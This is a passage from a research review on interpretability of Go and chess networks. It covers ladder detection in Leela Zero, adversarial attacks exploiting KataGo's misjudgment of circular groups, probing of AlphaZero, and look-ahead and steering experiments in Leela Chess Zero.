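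The experiments also covered only ladders running from the upper right to the lower left, with simple breakers and two starting lengths. The network judged shorter and longer ladders much less accurately. Du suggests that long ladders are rare in its training games because players seldom play them out.

Direction matters because a convolutional network does not automatically treat a rotated board like the original. Leela Zero handled all four ladder directions about equally well but had separate mechanisms for them, whereas a human player has one idea of a ladder. Two other researchers, Naomi Bashkansky and Oliver Hayman, found that each of the other directions appeared to have its own early indicator with a large effect, which makes the result less likely to be a peculiarity of one channel.

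### A prediction about passing

Du also studied how the network turns its final activations into moves. Du got a rough view of this process with the logit lens, which applies the network's last stage, the one that produces move probabilities, to the activations of earlier layers. On two example boards, the most likely moves stood out by layer 10, but the full set of probabilities did not closely resemble the final set until after layer 30.

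*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), a study of a chess network, notes that Du's logit lens analysis used only divergence metrics. These measure the overall difference between two sets of probabilities but do not show whether a correct move was ahead at one layer and fell behind at the next.

The weights of the last stage allowed a more specific test. This stage combines the 256 channels into two grids, then produces 362 outputs, one for each board point and one for passing. For ordinary moves, it mostly copies the values in the grids. One grid is shifted down by a row, which leaves its top row free for information about passing. The other grid also weakly influences the pass output, and its third row from the bottom contributes the most.

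Du predicted from this that strong moves in the third row from the bottom would make the network more likely to pass, although such moves give a player no reason to pass. The test used four rotations of one artificial position, each with the strong moves along a different side. The rotations are equivalent in Go, and the network gave nearly the same probabilities to the corresponding moves. But it was two to three times as likely to pass when the strong moves were in the predicted row.

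The prediction is good evidence that Du read this part of the network correctly, since no one would have guessed it from the rules or strategy of Go. But it concerns a quirk of the output stage, not how the network computes when passing is a good move.

Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game*, also changed the board and left the activations alone. They removed stones and measured the effect on KataGo's value network. If v is the network's estimate of White's advantage, the joint effect of stones a and b is

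I(a, b) = v(both) − v(only a) − v(only b) + v(neither)

A positive value means that the stones help White more together than their separate effects would suggest. Zhou and colleagues extended this to larger sets, analyzing ten stones at a time while keeping the rest of the board fixed. Between 80 and 85 percent of the possible interactions had negligible effects. Their method favors this finding because it selects the simplest set of interactions that fits the results.

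Professional players helped find many combinations of stones that matched familiar shapes and a few that conflicted with normal understanding. Finding these combinations can show which stones affect an evaluation together, but not whether the network has an internal signal for the shape, so it does not replace probes or activation patching.

### From the policy network to the move

Du ran Leela Zero without search, so the patching experiments do not show what move the full agent would have played. Some evidence on that comes from an Australian amateur. In March 2020, xela, in *How LZ reads out ladders*, tested seven Leela Zero networks on a ladder that worked and one that a breaker spoiled. The table gives the probability that each policy network assigned to starting the ladder, and whether the agent chose well after 2,000 simulations:

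| Network | Layers | Probability, working ladder | Probability, broken ladder | Right choice, working | Right choice, broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 5 | 28% | 29% | No | Yes |
| 57 | 5 | 54% | 57% | Yes | Yes |
| 91 | 6 | 53% | 54% | Yes | Yes |
| 116 | 10 | 50% | 47% | Yes | No |
| 157 | 15 | 88% | 93% | Yes | No |
| 173 | 20 | 78% | 82% | Yes | No |
| 258 | 40 | 97% | 3% | Yes | Yes |

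Only the 40-layer policy network clearly distinguished the two ladders. The others gave the move about the same probability in both positions. Distance alone does not explain the difference, because the breaker was 12 points from the ladder move and ten layers can carry information about 20 points. The 40-layer network may have had more capacity to learn the distinction, but it also came from a later stage of the project.

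Search made up for the weakness in some of the smaller networks. Network 57 initially favored the broken ladder but rejected it after about 500 simulations. Network 45 chose the same alternative move in both positions, so its correct answer on the broken ladder may have been luck.

In the networks with 10 to 20 layers, search did not correct the mistake. Network 116's policy gave White's broken ladder a probability of 47 percent and Black's escape only 6 percent, which steered the search away from the moves that would have exposed the mistake. The search used only 34 of its 2,000 simulations on the escape. It followed the ladder partway and stopped at a position that the network rated as 79 percent for White.

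This was a single pair of positions, and several stones besides the breaker had changed color between them. Another forum member, Uberdude, suggested moving the breaker one point at a time until it no longer stopped the ladder, to see whether the 40-layer network's response changed at the same move. That would test whether the network had learned where a breaker has to be or had only associated ladders toward the upper right with the color of the stones there.

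## What do KataGo's misjudged circular groups show about its concepts?

Du traced a skill that Leela Zero's network already had, whereas KataGo's errors with circular groups reveal a skill its network lacks. KataGo is stronger than any human in ordinary games, yet amateurs have beaten it by getting it to form a circular group, which its network wrongly evaluates as safe.

### What KataGo's network receives

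Unlike Leela Zero's network, KataGo's receives facts that ordinary code has already computed. According to *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, these inputs mark every stone whose group has one, two or three liberties, every stone that a ladder would capture, and every move that would catch an enemy group in a ladder. They also mark areas that would stay safe even if their owner passed every turn.

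KataGo is a poor subject for some probes because its inputs already mark ladders and groups with two liberties. A probe that finds either in layer 20 may just be detecting a copy of the input. A probe for larger liberty counts would be more informative, because the inputs do not distinguish a group with four liberties from one with ten.

KataGo's author, David Wu, also trained a version without these inputs and without two small rules for ending games. It reached the same strength after about 1.55 times as much training. A network like this would be a better choice for probing liberties and ladders.

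KataGo is also trained to output a prediction of who will own each point at the end of the game, so researchers don't need to fit a probe to see which groups it evaluates as safe.

### A test of whether a group is safe

The board below is a made-up miniature of a circular group, and it is Black's turn:

```
      a  b  c  d  e  f  g  h  i
  1   .  .  .  .  W  .  .  .  .
  2   .  .  W  W  .  W  W  .  .
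  3   .  W  B  B  B  B  B  W  .
  4   .  W  B  W  W  W  B  W  .
  5   .  W  B  W  .  W  B  W  .
  6   .  W  B  W  .  W  B  W  .
  7   .  W  B  B  B  B  B  W  .
  8   .  .  W  W  W  W  W  .  .
  9   .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
```

Black's 16 stones form a closed ring around seven white stones, and White surrounds the ring. The ring has two liberties, e2 and e6. Black can save it by playing inside, at e5 or e6, which leads to the capture of the seven white stones. If Black plays elsewhere, White plays e2 and captures the ring on the next turn.

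If the stone on c3 were white, the group would no longer be circular. Black's other 15 stones would still connect the long way round, they would have the same two liberties, and the same moves would save them. A player who understands when groups are safe should therefore judge the two boards alike.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023, first released in 2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an attacking program that exploits such groups. It learned by playing against a fixed copy of KataGo, and its search used KataGo's policy network to predict KataGo's replies. The attacker is a weak player that lost to a novice on the research team. It beats KataGo by leaving a few apparently dead stones for KataGo to enclose, then slowly surrounding the ring KataGo builds around them.

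In one game that the team's Go expert analyzed, KataGo could have saved its ring at any time before move 189. The expert thought even a player with a few months' experience might have found a saving move. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99 percent for most of a game, and the estimate often collapsed one move before the capture.

These games are therefore a behavioral test of whether KataGo can tell that a group is in danger. KataGo loses the game if it does not rescue the ring, whereas the Hex agent may have filled dead cells because it was winning anyway. The expert learned the method from the attacker's games and won more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server, so the failure does not depend on one memorized sequence of moves.

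When KataGo saves a circular group, that is weaker evidence that it recognized the danger. Wang and colleagues examined ten games that the attacker lost, and in six of them KataGo broke out with moves that would also have made sense as routine play by someone far ahead. An early KataGo network often survived a version of the attack similarly, by making many defensive moves it did not need.

### How much does search help?

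KataGo's search corrects some of the network's mistakes. Wang and colleagues studied six positions in which KataGo's losing move came three moves before the capture. With 1,600 simulations, KataGo chose a losing move in all six. It found a winning move in two of them with 50,000 simulations and in five with 500,000.

When opponents searched more, however, the attacker won with traps that took longer to close. Wang and colleagues took five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million simulations per move, and gave it a billion simulations to find a way out. It chose a losing move in all five. A search that stops before the capture has to rely on the value network, which evaluates the ring as safe.

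The table gives the attackers' win rates. The researchers retrained the attacker for each later network, so a higher rate can reflect a better attacker as well as a weaker defense.

| Network under attack | Simulations per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022 | No search | 100% |
| | 4,096 | 97% |
| | 1 million | 82% |
| | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
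| | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 4,096 | 75% |
| | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defense | 4,096 | 59% |
| | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The figures for 1 million and 10 million simulations come from only 50 games each, and the figure for 100,000 from 40.

### Training on circular groups

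In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting about 0.08 percent of its training games from circular positions that Wu had chosen by hand. By May 2023, the original attacker won 5.9 percent of games against the policy network alone and none of 400 games against KataGo with 1,600 simulations. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47 percent of games against KataGo with 4,096 simulations. It still captured circular groups, but now formed them at the side of the board instead of in the corner.

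Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, found the same pattern in later networks. The May 2024 network had trained on circular positions for more than a year, yet a new attacker beat it by creating larger, oblong rings. Tseng and colleagues also ran nine rounds of training KataGo against the latest attacker, then training the attacker against the improved KataGo. With at least a small search, KataGo usually learned to beat the attackers it had met, but the next attacker found another kind of circular group.

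These variations make little difference to a human player. The defense is to capture the stones inside the ring before the opponent captures the ring. KataGo seems to have learned to handle particular kinds of ring without learning this general rule, much as the Gomoku agents trained with a handwritten module learned particular defensive patterns.

Tseng and colleagues go further and say that Go programs "fail to represent" circular shapes. Their games show that KataGo's play does not fit the concept of a safe group when the group is circular. They cannot show that KataGo fails to represent the shape, because its activations could still distinguish circular groups from others.

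Another of their attacks shows more clearly that a network can have information without using it. It exploits the superko rule, which forbids a move that would recreate an earlier board position. KataGo gives away two stones in a position where the rule then prevents it from taking one back, and the attacker won 91 percent of games this way against KataGo with 512 simulations. KataGo's inputs include which version of the rule applies. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a post about the attacks, Wu reported that changing this input in such positions did not change the network's predictions. Superko hardly ever matters in ordinary games, so training does little to make the network account for it.

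### Are convolutions to blame?

The first programs known to misjudge circular groups all used convolutional networks, which pass information across the board one neighborhood at a time. To test whether this design caused the errors, Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program entirely on games against itself, using a vision transformer, a network that can compare distant points within a single layer. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, rates the program as just short of superhuman with 32,768 simulations per move.

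The original attacker had never trained against the transformer, but it won 2.5 percent of games when the transformer used 512 simulations. An attacker with further training won 78 percent of games when the transformer used 65,536. The transformer also misjudged circular groups on boards as small as 11 by 11, so the failure does not require convolutions. However, the transformer had trained for a relatively short time, and its attacker had used more than four times as much computing power in total. A deeper or more thoroughly trained transformer might do better.

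Network design can still affect how often the failure occurs. ResTNet, the network from *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* that did better at predicting ladders, combines convolutional and transformer layers. It and a purely convolutional network were trained on the same million human games, then each played the attacker from 24 positions that already contained a circular group. The attacker succeeded in 70.4 percent of games against the convolutional network and 23.9 percent against ResTNet.

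They also compared each network's ownership predictions with the correct result. Ownership runs from −1 for White to 1 for Black, so a fully confident wrong prediction has a squared error of 4 and a prediction of 0 has a squared error of 1. The average squared error was 2.58 for the convolutional network and 1.07 for ResTNet. If every prediction had been fully confident, these averages would mean that the networks were wrong about 65 and 27 percent of the time, close to the attacker's success rates. But predictions near 0 for every ring could also produce an average near 1, so the average alone does not show that ResTNet usually predicted the correct owner.

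### Wu's explanation

In a discussion on the website LessWrong in early 2023, Wu suggested that KataGo counts liberties by passing partial totals from stone to stone. Each stone adds its own liberties to the total it receives from one side and passes the result to the other. This can be written as

m(i→j) = ℓ(i) + the sum of m(k→i) over all neighbors k of i except j

where ℓ(i) is the number of liberties next to stone i, and m(i→j) is the total that stone i passes to its neighbor j. Only neighboring stones in the same group exchange totals. The formula assumes that no liberty touches two stones of the group, as on the small board above.

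If the stone on c3 is white, Black's group is an open chain. Each total stops growing once it includes every liberty up to the end of the chain, and every stone ends up with the correct count of two. If c3 is black, the group is a closed loop of 16 stones, and a total passed all the way around it counts the same two liberties again.

A KataGo network with 40 blocks has 80 convolutions in its blocks. If each convolution passed the liberty totals one stone further, the totals would travel around the ring five times in each direction. Each circuit would add two liberties, so the totals reaching a stone from its two neighbors would add up to 20, although the group has only two liberties. This is the most extreme case, since a real network need not use every layer for counting.

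Wu argues that training would not correct such a shortcut, because large rings whose safety is in doubt probably occur in fewer than 0.1 percent of natural games. A correct method would have to track which stones it had already counted, which is harder to learn. Small rings, such as the stones around a one-point eye, are common and a few layers can cover them, so the network can learn them separately.

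### What supports it

Edited boards give the best evidence that the closed ring matters in itself, and not only because it surrounds something. Wu found that the misjudgment disappears when he breaks the ring, even if the stones inside remain surrounded. Wang and colleagues made pairs of similar boards, most of which differed in the color of one stone or two adjacent ones. Breaking the ring barely changed the score and left the best moves the same, but it dramatically changed many KataGo networks' evaluations.

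In the Go forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, RobertJasiek asked how Wu could know what the network had generalized without reverse-engineering it. Wu replied, "Definitely it's not proven!", but pointed to the ownership predictions, which changed sharply when he connected a group into a ring but not when he made other changes to the board. Wu had also trained shallow networks in which information about an eye spread only part of the way along a large group, so the networks stopped predicting that the most distant stones were safe. This fits the idea that this information travels step by step. Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo made the same errors on circular groups.

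The transformer's failure weakens the part of the explanation that depends on convolutions. Wu had said earlier that he did not know whether a transformer would have the problem. In his later comment on *Beyond the Board*, he put more weight on the training data. He argued that self-play covers ordinary fights between groups fairly well, but what the network learns from them does not carry over to circular groups, which are too rare for it to learn separately. This explanation fits both convolutional networks and transformers, but it leaves open what either one computes.

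KataGo's inputs are hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the hypothesis. They include the number of liberties for any group with three or fewer, so the network has the correct count as the ring comes close to capture. Yet its estimate often stays wrong until the last move. The network may ignore this input and rely on its own count. Or it may be miscounting eyes rather than liberties, since a group with only two liberties is safe if each is a separate eye. If information about a single eye travels around the ring in both directions, a stone could receive it twice, and the network could evaluate the group as having two eyes.

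These possibilities cannot be distinguished from play alone, because a network would leave the ring undefended whether it counted liberties repeatedly, counted an eye twice or had simply learned to treat closed rings as strong. Wu said he was over 70 percent confident that his account is broadly right, but acknowledged that he had no explicit confirmation.

### What happens inside the network

Wang and colleagues compared activations on their paired boards, using the network without search. In layer 26 of about 40, two or three of the 256 channels differed strongly across the whole board depending on whether the ring was closed. The same channels also differed when the June 2022 network and a later one that had trained on circular positions evaluated the same ring. They showed no unusual difference when the researchers changed a stone on a board where the ring was already broken.

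This suggests that the network's activations distinguish closed rings from broken ones, contrary to the claim that it fails to represent them. But the evidence comes from only a few boards, and no probe has tested whether the distinction holds on others. The channels could also reflect the network's incorrect evaluation of the group as safe. They still differed, though more faintly, on a pair of boards where the group was safe either way, which is some evidence that they respond to the ring itself.

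The comparison does not show that the network causally uses these channels, because nobody intervened on them. Du's patching of Leela Zero's ladder channel suggests a test. A researcher could run KataGo on a closed ring but replace the activations of the two most prominent channels with those from the broken ring. If the network then evaluated the closed ring correctly, that would show the channels affect its judgment. The networks with and without circular training began to diverge several layers before layer 26, so the mistake may also start earlier.

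Testing Wu's hypothesis would take a more specific experiment. A researcher could train a probe to count liberties on ordinary groups that have at least four, then apply it to rings. If Wu is right, the probe's count should rise from layer to layer as the totals go around the ring, and it should rise faster on a small ring than on a large one with the same number of liberties. The researcher could then stop the totals from passing through one stone by patching in activations from a board where the ring is open at that point. If this corrected both the count and the ownership prediction, it would be strong evidence for the hypothesis.

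As of December 2026, no published probe or intervention appears to have tested Wu's idea. In the discussion where Wu proposed it, Du mentioned that one group of researchers had looked into a problem related to liberty counting but had not got far.

### Endgames with a known answer

Circular groups are rare, so KataGo's errors on them are weak evidence about its accuracy elsewhere. *Analysing KATAGO* (Husna and Müller, 2025) tests KataGo on endgame puzzles that a computer can solve exactly. Most of each board is settled, and the remaining fights are separate enough for the solver to analyze one at a time and then combine the results. In the original puzzles, White moves first and wins by half a point with perfect play, so even a tiny error by White loses the game.

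The table shows how often KataGo's stronger network chose a winning or otherwise optimal move:

| Test positions | Number | No search | 100 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original puzzles | 22 | 58.2% | 73.6% |
| Puzzles redrawn to separate the fights | 22 | 61.8% | 77.3% |
| Positions from perfectly played endings | 126 | 94.3% | 98.3% |
| Positions made from parts of one puzzle | 371 | 99.6% | 99.7% |

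The last two sets are easier, partly because many of their positions have four to ten correct moves. KataGo played the solver from positions in the third set, using 500 simulations per move, and kept the win in 90.8 percent of games. Keeping the win required several correct moves in a row.

More search did not always help. In one puzzle, KataGo found a winning move after about 1,600 simulations, then switched to a losing one as the search continued. Its estimates for the losing moves had stayed high throughout. In another puzzle, it never chose the only winning move, even with more than 200,000 simulations.

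The study also distinguished playing a winning move from playing the most valuable one. In 345 positions from the last set, several moves won, but one was clearly worth the most locally. Without search, the stronger network chose a winning move every time but the most valuable one only 72.8 percent of the time. As with the Hex agent's slow wins, training for victory did little to favor the better of two winning moves.

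Husna and Müller conclude that the network has not learned the correct relative values of some endgame moves. They measured moves and search statistics, not activations, so the network could encode these values more accurately than its play reflects.

### Stone combinations and attention maps

Some of the stone combinations that Zhou and colleagues found in KataGo's value network puzzled the professional players who studied them. In one game, a combination of three stones raised White's estimated chance of winning, while another combination that shared two of those stones lowered it.

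Such conflicts might reveal something professionals have missed. They might equally be mistakes, like KataGo's misjudgment of circular groups, or side effects of removing stones and creating a position that would never occur in play.

*AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (October 2026) also uses KataGo's outputs rather than its activations. It uses the ownership predictions to map how strongly groups of stones and contested areas affect one another. The map would reproduce KataGo's errors, so it could show a doomed circular group as a source of strength.

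The ResTNet paper examines maps of how strongly each point in the network draws on information from the others. In Go, one map highlighted white stones that survived to the end of the game, another highlighted areas that neither player had secured, and a third highlighted three black stones in a ladder and the stone that could rescue them. The paper interprets these as the concepts of life and death, uncertain territory and ladders, and it interprets maps from Hex as winning chains and virtual connections.

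The network has three transformer layers with four sets of attention values each, and every set contains a separate map for each of the 361 points. That makes 4,332 maps for a single position, so a few may resemble a familiar concept by chance. Those maps may also play no part in the network's decisions, like the ladder-shaped channels in Leela Zero. The developers of ResTNet did not alter the attention values. To test whether the network uses the pattern in the map, researchers could stop information from the rescuing stone reaching the three black stones, then check whether the network still chose to run.

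## How do the Hex and Go findings compare with chess?

KataGo's play cannot show whether its network fails to detect closed rings or detects them but misjudges them. Chess researchers have come closer to answering this kind of question because some have both probed a network and changed its activations on the same positions. The main probing study, by McGrath and colleagues, dates from the same period as the Hex study and has similar limits. The later experiments used Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that is built on AlphaZero's method and is separate from the Go engine Leela Zero.

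### What probes read from AlphaZero

McGrath and colleagues probed an AlphaZero chess network with 20 residual layers and 16,384 activations per layer. They fitted a linear probe for each concept at each layer, and repeated this for copies of the network saved during one million training steps. A penalty pushed most of each probe's weights to zero, so a high score means a small share of the activations can predict the concept.

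For yes-or-no concepts, they rescaled accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect probe scores 1. For concepts with a numerical value, they used

r² = 1 − Σ(c − ĉ)² / Σ(c − c̄)²

where c is the true value for a position, ĉ is the probe's prediction and c̄ is the average over all the test positions. A perfect probe scores 1, and a probe that always predicts the average scores 0.

Once the network had trained for 64,000 steps, probes predicted Stockfish's total evaluation of a position with an r² above 0.75 after ten layers. Probes also accurately detected whether the player to move could capture the enemy queen and whether the opponent was threatening checkmate in one move. For many concepts, probes did badly on the raw board and on the untrained network, so training had made the information easier to read.

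Other concepts scored poorly at every layer, and a disproportionate number of them concerned pawns. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the penalty on the probes may have lowered these scores. A board usually has more pawns than any other kind of piece, so information about them may be spread over more activations than the probe can use. The low scores are therefore weak evidence that AlphaZero ignores pawn structure.

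The probe's worst errors in predicting Stockfish's total evaluation included 12 positions that it rated better for White than Stockfish did. In all 12, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's formula doesn't have to account for a half-finished exchange, because its search continues until the exchange is over, but AlphaZero's network sometimes has to evaluate a position in the middle of one. The probe may have disagreed with Stockfish's evaluation because AlphaZero's activations contained information that the evaluation left out.

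### Do the layers match those in Hex?

In the trained chess network, the scores for many concepts rose over roughly the first ten layers and then stayed level, but the score for mate threats kept rising through the whole network. Stockfish's terms for threats, material and imbalance were easiest to read from an early layer and became much harder to read later. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the later layers either use this information and discard it, or encode it in a form that a linear probe cannot read.

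Lovering and colleagues saw the same pattern in McGrath and colleagues' chess plots as in Hex, where short-term concepts were clearest in the final layers and long-term ones in the middle. They classed being in check as short-term and material imbalance as long-term, and noted that check was clearest higher in the network than material imbalance. This is their informal interpretation. McGrath and colleagues did not sort concepts this way or test for a difference.

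Some of the chess results fit this interpretation. Mate threats are short-term and were clearest in late layers, while the total evaluation was easiest to read at layer 10 of 20. Stockfish's threats term does not fit, because it scores attacks on pieces, which often matter within a move or two, but it faded in the later layers. Lovering and colleagues put it in neither group. The bishop pair also fits poorly. It is usually a lasting advantage, but *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) describes it as clearest in AlphaZero's middle to late layers.

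Even if the Hex and chess results matched closely, they could have different causes. AlphaZero's chess network is convolutional, like Leela Zero's, so it needs about four layers to detect a bishop's attack from one corner to the opposite corner. Distance alone can therefore make a concept appear in a later layer of the chess network, but not in Jones's Hex network, which is fully connected.

A third network showed a more general decline in probe accuracy. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, probed a transformer with 270 million parameters that learned from Stockfish's evaluations, not self-play, and plays at grandmaster level without search. They tested six strategic themes, including control of the center and knight outposts (strong, secure squares for a knight), at layers 2, 5, 10 and 15 of 18. Accuracy was typically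 80 to 85 percent in the early layers with their best method, and 50 to 65 percent by layer 15.

Lomasov and colleagues found that their probes read these six themes less well from deeper layers. This does not establish their broader conclusion that the deeper layers drift toward "alien" representations. The scores also depended heavily on the type of probe. One probe received every activation in a layer, about 81,000 numbers per position, but did worse than simpler probes that received 1,024. The information was available to the larger probe, so it probably scored low because fitting so many inputs is difficult with at most 1,500 standard positions.

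Lomasov and colleagues also tested probes on Chess960, a form of chess with a random starting arrangement of pieces. Probes fitted to standard chess lost between 1.5 and 11.7 percentage points on 240 Chess960 positions, although the paper's summary describes the drop as 10 to 20 percent. Lomasov and colleagues take the drop as evidence that the network relies on memorized patterns. It could equally mean that the probes had picked up features specific to standard chess, even if the network had not.

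The other studies do not support a general rule that human concepts fade with depth. The nearly winning Hex templates were clearest in the last layers, and the words in teachers' comments on Go were also clearest in late layers. In most of these results, information closely tied to the next move or the outcome of the game tends to be clearest late in the network. Probes cannot show whether it is there because the network uses it to choose a move.

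### Did chess concepts appear in the same order?

For many chess concepts, probe scores stayed low until about 32,000 training steps and then rose quickly. The policy network's choice of openings changed at almost the same time. At the start of training, it gave every reply to White's most common first move about the same probability. Between 25,000 and 60,000 steps, the combined probability of four popular replies rose from 20 to 80 percent.

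The two studies give no reason to think that concepts develop relatively earlier in chess than in Hex. The Hex agent's play began to improve about halfway through the checkpoints, while 32,000 steps is only 3.2 percent of the chess run, but Jones spaced the Hex checkpoints exponentially. On the same scale, going from 1,000 to a million steps in the chess run takes about ten doublings, and 32,000 comes after five of them. This agreement depends on starting the count at 1,000 steps, so it is not evidence that the two games follow the same law.

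The chess study cannot confirm the main Hex timing result, that play improved before probe accuracy did. McGrath and colleagues did not have a behavioral test for each concept, and they analyzed the policy network without search, so they could not see whether the search used a concept well before the network encoded it.

They did compare the concepts with the value network's output. If c is a list of concept values for a position, they chose weights w and a constant b so that

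v̂ = tanh(w·c + b)

came as close as possible to AlphaZero's evaluation v. Here tanh keeps the estimate between −1 and 1. Material had a clear weight after 2,000 steps. King safety, threats and mobility gained clear weights only after 8,000, and these grew substantially from 32,000 onward. When the list contained only differences in piece counts, the weights settled near the values that players learn as beginners, such as a queen being worth far more than a knight.

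Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author, reached a similar view from games between different versions of AlphaZero. The version from 32,000 training steps won all 100 games against the one from 16,000, which he thought had only a crude grasp of material. He thought the main improvement after that was in king safety. He made these judgments before seeing the other results, but they are still one expert's reading of the games.

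In this study, Stockfish's imbalance term comes closest to being a concept that AlphaZero encodes but does not use. Probes could read it from early layers but not from the last one, and it had almost no weight in a regression predicting the network's value estimate, v. But a low regression weight is weak evidence that the network doesn't use a concept. If the network uses imbalance to estimate material, imbalance can add little to the prediction even though the network depends on it.

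McGrath and colleagues say that their methods measure correlation. They did not try to change a concept because changing one can also change another. For example, if a queen shields its king from an enemy rook, moving the queen out of the way ends the rook's threat to the queen but puts the king in check. They considered changing the activations directly, but warned that this might push the network into a state it never normally enters and make its later calculations meaningless.

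### Reading a later move from Leela Chess Zero

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) did change the activations. They studied a 15-layer transformer from Leela Chess Zero, run without search. It learned from an earlier network's search results rather than from its own games. The network keeps a separate list of activations for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can change the activations on one square and see what happens.

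In one of Jenner and colleagues' puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White then checkmates with a rook move to h4. A player who finds the knight move by calculation has to foresee the rook move, so the researchers looked at the square where the player's second move would land, here h4.

They used activation patching with pairs of boards that differed in one small detail, such as an extra piece. They kept pairs where the change greatly affected the Leela network's choice of move but barely affected a weaker network's, which made it less likely that a simple rule of thumb explained the difference. They then copied the activations for one square at one layer from the altered board into the network's run on the original board, and measured how much the log odds of the correct move, log(p / (1 − p)), fell.

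In early layers, the altered square mattered most. The landing square of the later move became important in the middle layers, and the landing square of the first move became important in late layers. At layer 10, replacing the activations on the later move's landing square lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to cut a probability of 50 percent to 13 percent. By comparison, the largest effect in each puzzle among squares outside these three groups averaged 0.55, enough to cut 50 percent to 37 percent.

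They also found a route by which the information could reach the first move. A transformer's attention heads transfer information between squares. In one head in layer 12, a single number controls how much information the first move's landing square receives from the later move's. Setting it to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, enough to cut a probability of 50 percent to 18 percent or less. Removing the head's other 4,095 connections together had a much smaller effect.

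The probe has the same form as this attention head. It gives every square y a score

score(y) = h_yᵀ Uᵀ V h_t

where t is the landing square of the first move, h_y and h_t are the activations on the two squares, and U and V are tables of weights that the researchers fit. The square with the highest score is the prediction for where the player's second move will land. After layer 12, the prediction was correct 92 percent of the time. The same kind of probe on a network with random weights reached 15 percent.

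The 92 percent applies only to puzzles the network solves. Jenner and colleagues began with 900,000 puzzles, removed those the weaker network could solve and kept those the Leela network got right, which left about 22,500. In 83 percent of these, compared with 47 percent of the original puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker when the squares differed. The result shows that the network can look ahead along one line of play in sharp positions, but not how often it does so in a normal game.

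This is the closest chess counterpart to Du's experiments with ladders in Leela Zero. Both studies changed a small detail on the board, ran the network without search, and found that a small part of its activations had a large effect on the move. But they suggest different mechanisms. Du concluded that Leela Zero judges ladders without playing them out, whereas in the chess network, activations on the square of a later move affected the choice. Both findings can be true, since the networks have different designs and a ladder can last for dozens of moves.

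Jenner and colleagues replaced all the activations on a square, including whatever the probe did not read. Their patching shows that these activations contain important information, and their probe shows that they encode the later move. The attention experiment makes it more likely that the important information is the later move. A stricter test would patch only the part of the activations that the probe reads.

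### Correct moves that later layers override

Jenner and colleagues excluded the puzzles that the network failed. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, first released in 2025 and since revised, studies these failures in the same network. It uses the logit lens, which Du had used on Leela Zero, to find the move the network would choose after each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, which the study calls forgotten puzzles, the correct first move was the top choice at some earlier layer but not in the final output. The study kept only those in which the network gave each of the player's later correct moves a probability above 50 percent once the earlier moves had been played.

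These are serious mistakes. In 45.6 percent of the puzzles, the correct line ends in checkmate. In 97.0 percent, the value network rated the position after the correct move as better for the player than the position after the policy network's move.

An earlier layer could have found the correct move by luck, so the study repeated the look-ahead experiments on puzzles where the network went on to drop that move. Patching produced a similar pattern across squares and layers, and a probe could read the later move with up to 79 percent accuracy, compared with 90 percent for solved puzzles. In some of these puzzles, patching had found look-ahead and the correct move still ranked first at the next-to-last layer. Cutting the single connection in the layer 12 head removed the move from first place at the next-to-last layer in 29.9 percent of them, compared with 9.8 percent for cutting all the head's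 other connections. Look-ahead therefore contributed to at least some of the correct answers that the network later dropped.

In 63.4 percent of the forgotten puzzles, the network still ranked the correct move first just before the last step of the last layer, then overrode it. Most of the solutions involved a sacrifice, and in 68.3 percent of the puzzles the network replaced the solution with a quiet move. The study attributes this to a learned preference for safe play, which is usually sensible but wrong in these positions.

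### What the steering results count

To test this explanation, the study changed the network's preferences with steering, which adds a fixed direction to the activations. It took its concepts from Stockfish's evaluation terms and measured how strongly the network preferred moves that raised each one:

Δc = Σ π(m) [c(after m) − c(before m)]

Here π(m) is the policy network's probability for move m. The study then found the direction in activation space that most increases this preference on average over ordinary positions. Adding the direction makes the network favor the concept more, and subtracting it has the opposite effect.

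The best result came from making the network give less priority to reducing the opponent's threats at the next-to-last layer. This restored the correct answer in 71.7 percent of the forgotten puzzles, excluding 53 that were also in the set used to choose the setting. The network had failed all of these puzzles before the intervention, so the figure can reflect only gains.

The effect on a general set of 10,000 puzzles is more informative. A puzzle counted as solved only if the network found all the player's moves or gave checkmate. With the strength of the change tuned on half the puzzles, the solve rate on the other half rose from 88.6 to 92.4 percent. With one fixed setting for the whole set, the network solved 519 puzzles it had failed before and failed 129 it had solved before.

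Steering fixed 62.4 percent of the forgotten puzzles in this set and 34.4 percent of those that no layer had solved. Given the total of 519, these percentages imply roughly 280 puzzles of the first kind and 240 of the second. Almost half the gains therefore came from puzzles with no earlier answer to restore. Steering may also help the network find aggressive moves that it would otherwise never rank first.

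A term such as threats might also work only because it marks captures or checks, which are common puzzle solutions. The study tested this for 31 concepts using a measure it calls encoding strength, which is how well a change in the concept separates one type of move (captures, checks, sacrifices or quiet moves) from the other candidates. Encoding strength is not a probe score, so a high value does not mean that the network encodes the concept.

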